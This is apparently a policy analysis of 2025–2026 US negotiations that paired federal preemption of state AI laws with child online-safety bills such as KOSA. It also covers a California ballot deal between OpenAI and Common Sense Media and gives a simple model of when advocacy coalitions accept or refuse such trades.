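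Joseph Hoefer, an AI lobbyist, told Axios (2025) that Blackburn's withdrawal from the compromise had "frozen whatever momentum was left" for KOSA, because she had walked away from a deal with the chair of the committee that would handle it. But California passed both SB 53 and SB 243 that autumn. The compromise would have put SB 53 at risk and required SB 243 to pass the undue burden test.

### The offer of June 2026

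That November, members of Congress again considered pairing preemption with child-safety bills. StateScoop's *Congress — again — considers preempting state AI laws* reports that the association of state technology chiefs urged them to reject preemption even in that form. In June 2026 the White House tried the same pairing, this time with Blackburn leading the Senate negotiations.

Axios' *White House, Hill relaunch effort to block state AI laws* first reported that the White House would support KOSA, the NO FAKES Act and age verification in return for Congress overriding some state AI laws. Blackburn's office said the package would bar state legislation only on the subjects it covered. Stan described the package as a three-year freeze on state AI regulation, but that seems to come from the separate Obernolte–Trahan draft.

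On 8 June, White House officials presented the idea to the American Principles Project, the Ethics and Public Policy Center, the National Center on Sexual Exploitation and the Rape, Abuse & Incest National Network. The officials met Apple, Meta, Google and xAI the same day, according to *White House's new push to block state AI laws* (2026). They presented five points to the advocates, according to people familiar with the meeting cited in *Republicans Face Last Chance Before Midterms to Protect Kids From Online Threats* (Mitchell, 2026): one on KOSA, two on app stores and app developers, and two on preemption.

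The preemption points went well beyond what Blackburn's office had described. They would have overridden state social media protections, including age verification and parental consent, as well as state versions of the GUARD Act. Biometric Update's *White House, Senate revive push to block state AI laws* recounts that in March the White House had recommended that states keep their traditional powers to protect children. A White House official said the June meetings were only meant to gather feedback and the administration had no position on the proposals.

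On those terms, the children's groups might have lost as much as any of their partners. They mainly asked that the package include the GUARD Act or another rule on children's use of chatbots, and that preemption be narrower, with strong federal rules replacing any state laws it removed. Jon Schweppe of the American Principles Project, who attended the meeting, thought the officials were receptive on chatbots. Pro-family groups also pressed for age checks on pornography sites. Daniel Cochrane of the Institute for Family Studies, which was not represented at the meeting, told Mitchell that preemption must always match the scope of the federal protections that come with it.

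Some child-safety advocates feared that the deal would limit what states could do later. One conservative advocate considered preemption normal, but not in exchange for anything broader than children's safety, and worried about blocking "some future action that we need on the state level". That worry is reasonable because the technology changes quickly, and a federal law written for the chatbots of 2026 could stop a state from dealing with whatever teenagers are using in 2029.

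Another advocate, who had worked on KOSA, was worried because Meta had reportedly dropped its opposition to the package. The advocate told Mitchell that a KOSA acceptable to Meta was probably "a KOSA that I wouldn't want". The Nexus of Privacy's *KOSA, the KIDS Act, AI, Bad Internet Bills* quotes a similar statement from Fight for the Future, a digital rights group that opposes KOSA. Meta had its own reason to like the deal. The App Store Accountability Act, part of the package, would make app stores verify users' ages, which could move some responsibility from Meta to Apple and Google. Those two companies opposed the act, so the offer divided the industry as well as the advocates.

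Free speech groups disliked the bills that the White House was offering in exchange for preemption. Stan reported that the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression said the bills would together "fundamentally change the internet as we know it". The deal also drew opposition from the side that wanted preemption. Loesel's employer, the James Madison Institute, wants relief from state AI rules, but Loesel (2026) argued in *A Pyrrhic Bargain on AI Preemption* that a narrow and still undefined preemption did not justify the harm to privacy and speech.

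Families whose children had died were left out of the discussions, and one of the mothers told Mitchell that this was "devastating". She wanted a strong bill that left the states free to act. In July, a bill that another bereaved family wanted became part of a deal. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that the White House arranged for Meta and Google to send lower-level executives to a Senate hearing instead of their chief executives. In return, the administration backed a bill on sentences for sexual extortion named after James Woods, who had died by suicide at 17 after someone blackmailed him. His parents condemned the deal and said the Act was "never intended to become a political bargaining chip".

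The talks quickly ran into trouble. Axios' *The kids' online safety push gets more complicated* reported that White House factions were divided over how much state law to override. On 29 June the House passed its KIDS Act without AI preemption. The bill also let states adopt stronger protections, according to Politico's *Kids’ safety package wins House approval* (2026). Advocates could now point to a children's bill that had won two-thirds of the votes without the trade, though many of them thought it was a poor bill.

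*Congressional stalemates take wind out of US digital policy sails* (Duball, 2026) reports that Trump met Blackburn and Cruz in the Oval Office on 20 July but did not endorse the package. That month ParentsSOS, a group of bereaved parents, asked the Senate Commerce Committee to take up KOSA unchanged, including its protections for state laws. The committee approved KOSA in August, but by early December neither KOSA nor Blackburn's package had become law.

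Mollenkamp (2026), in *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*, reports that some advocates were meanwhile looking to the defence bill, which Congress passes every year, as another way to pass online safety legislation. A set of amendments to the Senate version included a measure by Hawley and Richard Durbin that would let more victims of online sexual exploitation sue platforms. Attaching the measure to the defence bill would also create a package, but one that did not require children's groups to give up state AI laws.

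### Handling the issues separately

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank affiliated with Daniel Castro's Center for Data Innovation, argued that Congress should pass preemption by itself and keep improving the children's and deepfake bills. ITIF warned that combining them "could sabotage the ongoing debate surrounding each of these issues". Congress was still arguing about flaws in the children's and deepfake bills, and tying them to preemption would pressure members to vote for unfinished work.

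Advocates can accept separate votes without sharing ITIF's aim. If preemption gets its own vote, nobody can use a children's bill to win votes for it, and in 2025 only one senator voted to keep it. Separate votes would also show which senators care about children's safety and which want to get rid of state laws.

But separation has drawbacks for groups whose bills are stuck. The Senate passed KOSA 91 to 3 in 2024, as part of a larger package, and it died in the House. A popular bill can wait for years when no powerful person needs it to pass, and a trade gives someone a reason to push for it. The order of separate votes also matters, because if Congress passed preemption first, children's groups could lose their state laws and still have no federal one. Blackburn sensibly said in 2025 that Congress should not block the states until it had passed KOSA and a privacy law.

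### A deal with OpenAI in California

A company can also offer a separate deal. After California's governor vetoed AB 1064 in October 2025, Common Sense Media proposed a ballot measure on children and AI. OpenAI then filed a rival measure. In January 2026 the two organizations merged their proposals into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act, and OpenAI pledged $10 million to the campaign.

The merged measure would have required AI companies to estimate users' ages, offer parental controls and undergo independent safety audits. It would also have restricted advertising aimed at children and designs that make them emotionally dependent on a chatbot. Both sides had good reasons to settle, since the charity could easily have lost to a rich company's competing measure, and the company would have had to spend an election year arguing with a children's charity.

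Encode and other advocacy groups asked OpenAI to withdraw the measure. They argued that it defined serious harm too narrowly, gave families no right to sue under it, and would be hard to strengthen later. The last objection is especially strong in California, where legislators cannot amend a law that voters have passed unless the law itself allows it or the voters agree. The sponsors abandoned the ballot campaign well before the November election and turned to the legislature, where other groups could ask for amendments.

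Everyone in this dispute wanted to protect children from AI products. They disagreed about whether getting audits and parental controls now was worth giving up lawsuits, and about how far to trust OpenAI. A shared goal as general as "AI should be safe for children" would not have settled whether Common Sense Media should sign.

### A model of the choice

A simple model with illustrative numbers helps to separate the reasons for accepting or refusing an offer. Suppose a deal gives a child-safety group a federal law that it values at 6, but removes state laws that it values at 4 and that a partner working on catastrophic risk values at 8. Accepting gains the group 6 − 4 = 2. If it refuses, it keeps the state laws and has a chance *p* of winning the same federal law later without giving them up, which is worth 6*p* on average. A group that considers only its own cause accepts if 2 is greater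 than 6*p*, which means *p* is below one third.

The two groups together lose 6 by the deal, since the partner's loss of 8 is larger than the child-safety group's gain of 2. But the child-safety group may not care about that. Let *w* be the weight it gives to its partner's loss, where 0 means indifference and 1 means that it minds the partner's loss as much as its own. It now accepts only if 2 − 8*w* is greater than 6*p*:

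| Weight on the partner's loss (*w*) | Value of accepting (2 − 8*w*) | Accepts if the chance of winning later (*p*) is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 33% |
| 0.1 | 1.2 | 20% |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 7% |
| 0.25 or more | 0 or less | Never accepts |

With these numbers, if the group minds its partner's loss only a quarter as much as its own, it refuses the separate deal even when it has no chance of winning the law later.

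A shared goal can raise *w* if the partner sincerely holds it. A children's charity that believes people should stay in control of AI has its own reason to want a state law on frontier models, so it would see losing the law as a loss to itself. Signing a statement of that goal just to be polite wouldn't make the charity value the law any more than before.

Joint effort can raise *p*, which may be more dependable because it doesn't require anyone to be unselfish. Suppose the charity alone has a 20% chance of winning its law later. Refusing is then worth 1.2, so with *w* at 0 it takes the deal. If its partner's staff, money and friendly senators would raise the chance to 40%, refusing is worth 2.4, and the charity turns the deal down for its own cause alone. The partner stands to lose 8, so it has good reason to work hard for a children's bill it might otherwise ignore. The September letter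 to the Senate left chatbot rules on an optional list, which gave children's groups little assurance of such help.

A shared goal cannot stop the other side from making a better offer. If the federal law were worth 9 to the charity instead of 6, accepting would gain it 5 before it weighed the effect on its partner. With *w* at 0.25, it would accept if 3 were greater than 9*p*, so it would again be tempted whenever *p* was below one third. A shared goal also cannot create votes, and if the House leadership will not schedule a bill, the partners' joint campaign may hardly change *p*.

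The model also assumes that the charity's refusal stops the deal, but in practice the White House can invite somebody else. If the deal is going to pass anyway, a group that refuses to take part doesn't protect its partner and loses its chance to improve the text. A promise to refuse is therefore worth much more when most of the well-known groups on an issue make it together.

Both real cases depended mostly on the charity's own gains and losses. In 2025 Blackburn seems to have thought children's groups would lose almost nothing under the compromise, until the analysis of the exemptions suggested otherwise. In 2026 the groups that met the White House tried to gain more by adding the GUARD Act and lose less by narrowing preemption. There is little sign that anyone in either year refused a deal for a partner's sake.

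The other partner's loss also depends on how broadly the preemption is written. If preemption in 2026 had covered only the subjects in Blackburn's package, the state laws on frontier models would probably have survived, and a catastrophic-risk group would have had little reason to ask its partner to refuse the deal. Under a broad version, the group could have lost everything it had won in California and New York. Partners should find out which version is on offer before they discuss loyalty.

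### The case for accepting

If a charity refuses a deal when a girl is 13 and the law arrives three years later, she will have gone without it for most of the years in which she needed it. The model can account for this delay by giving a later law a lower value. If delay reduces the value from 6 to 4, a group with *w* at 0 accepts the deal whenever 2 is greater than 4*p*, which means whenever *p* is below one half. KOSA's history suggests that a low *p* is realistic, since more than two years have passed since 91 senators voted for it.

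Refusal also affects children unequally. A child in California keeps the protection of the state's laws, but a child in a state without such laws has no such protection. That second child would gain from a federal law and lose little from preemption, at least for now. A national charity has to answer to both families, and the second might object if it refused a law partly to protect California's rules on frontier developers.

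Representative Bill Foster voted for the KIDS Act despite his reservations, telling Politico, "You've gotta vote for things that are imperfect all the time in this business." Schweppe took the same view of the White House's AI framework, telling The Daily Signal, "We just have to make deals."

These are serious arguments, but only for a law that would actually reduce harm. A weak federal law that replaces stronger state ones could leave children worse off from the first day. Preemption is also hard to undo, and states would lose more by it now than in June. After the November elections, Lau and colleagues count 30 Democratic governors and six more states under full Democratic control, so the states may soon write more AI laws than they could have before. Democratic control of Congress probably also improves the chance of a good children's bill, though the bill will still need Republican votes.

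A children's charity could reasonably accept a deal that included KOSA's duty of care and overrode state laws only where it provided equally strong protection. The five points of June 2026, as the people at the meeting described them, fell well short of that.

### Safeguards

Partners can promise to tell each other about any offer that affects another partner's issue. The notice has to come within hours, because the 2025 compromise lasted only about a day. Officials often ask for confidentiality in early talks, but a partner can usually reveal that an offer exists and which state laws it would affect without sharing names or drafts. Any partner that cannot promise even this should say so when it joins.

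Someone also has to read the exact wording before anyone praises the deal. In 2025 a few words about undue burdens nearly cancelled the exemptions that Blackburn thought she had won. Coalitions could pay a lawyer to be available at short notice, and partners could agree not to endorse a deal based only on a summary. Some child-safety advocates did this in June 2026, withholding their support until they could see Blackburn's text.

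Minimum conditions help most if the partners agree on them before an offer arrives. Cochrane's rule is a good candidate, because a children's group, a union and a safety group could each use it to protect the laws they care about. The September letter's demand for a federal floor is stricter. If either condition is in writing, a charity can tell a senator exactly what is wrong with an offer, and it does not have to tell bereaved parents that it refused as a favour to an ally. The partners who benefit from a refusal should also write down what they will do in return, such as which children's bill they will campaign for, by when and with how many staff.

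A vow never to settle separately would probably keep out groups whose first duty is to their members. A better rule would let a partner accept a deal if it tells the others first, explains publicly which of the agreed conditions the deal fails to meet, and does not use the coalition's name. The others would then be free to oppose the deal publicly.

Partners should give this warning before they agree to a deal. In *The plan to trade kids' safety rules for AI preemption*, Zweifel-Keegan still saw a "serious chilling effect" on relations between Blackburn and Cruz almost a year after she abandoned their agreement. If a charity says from the start that it might accept KOSA on certain terms, it does less damage to trust by later accepting them, and it can return to campaigning with the same partners for whistleblower protection the following month.
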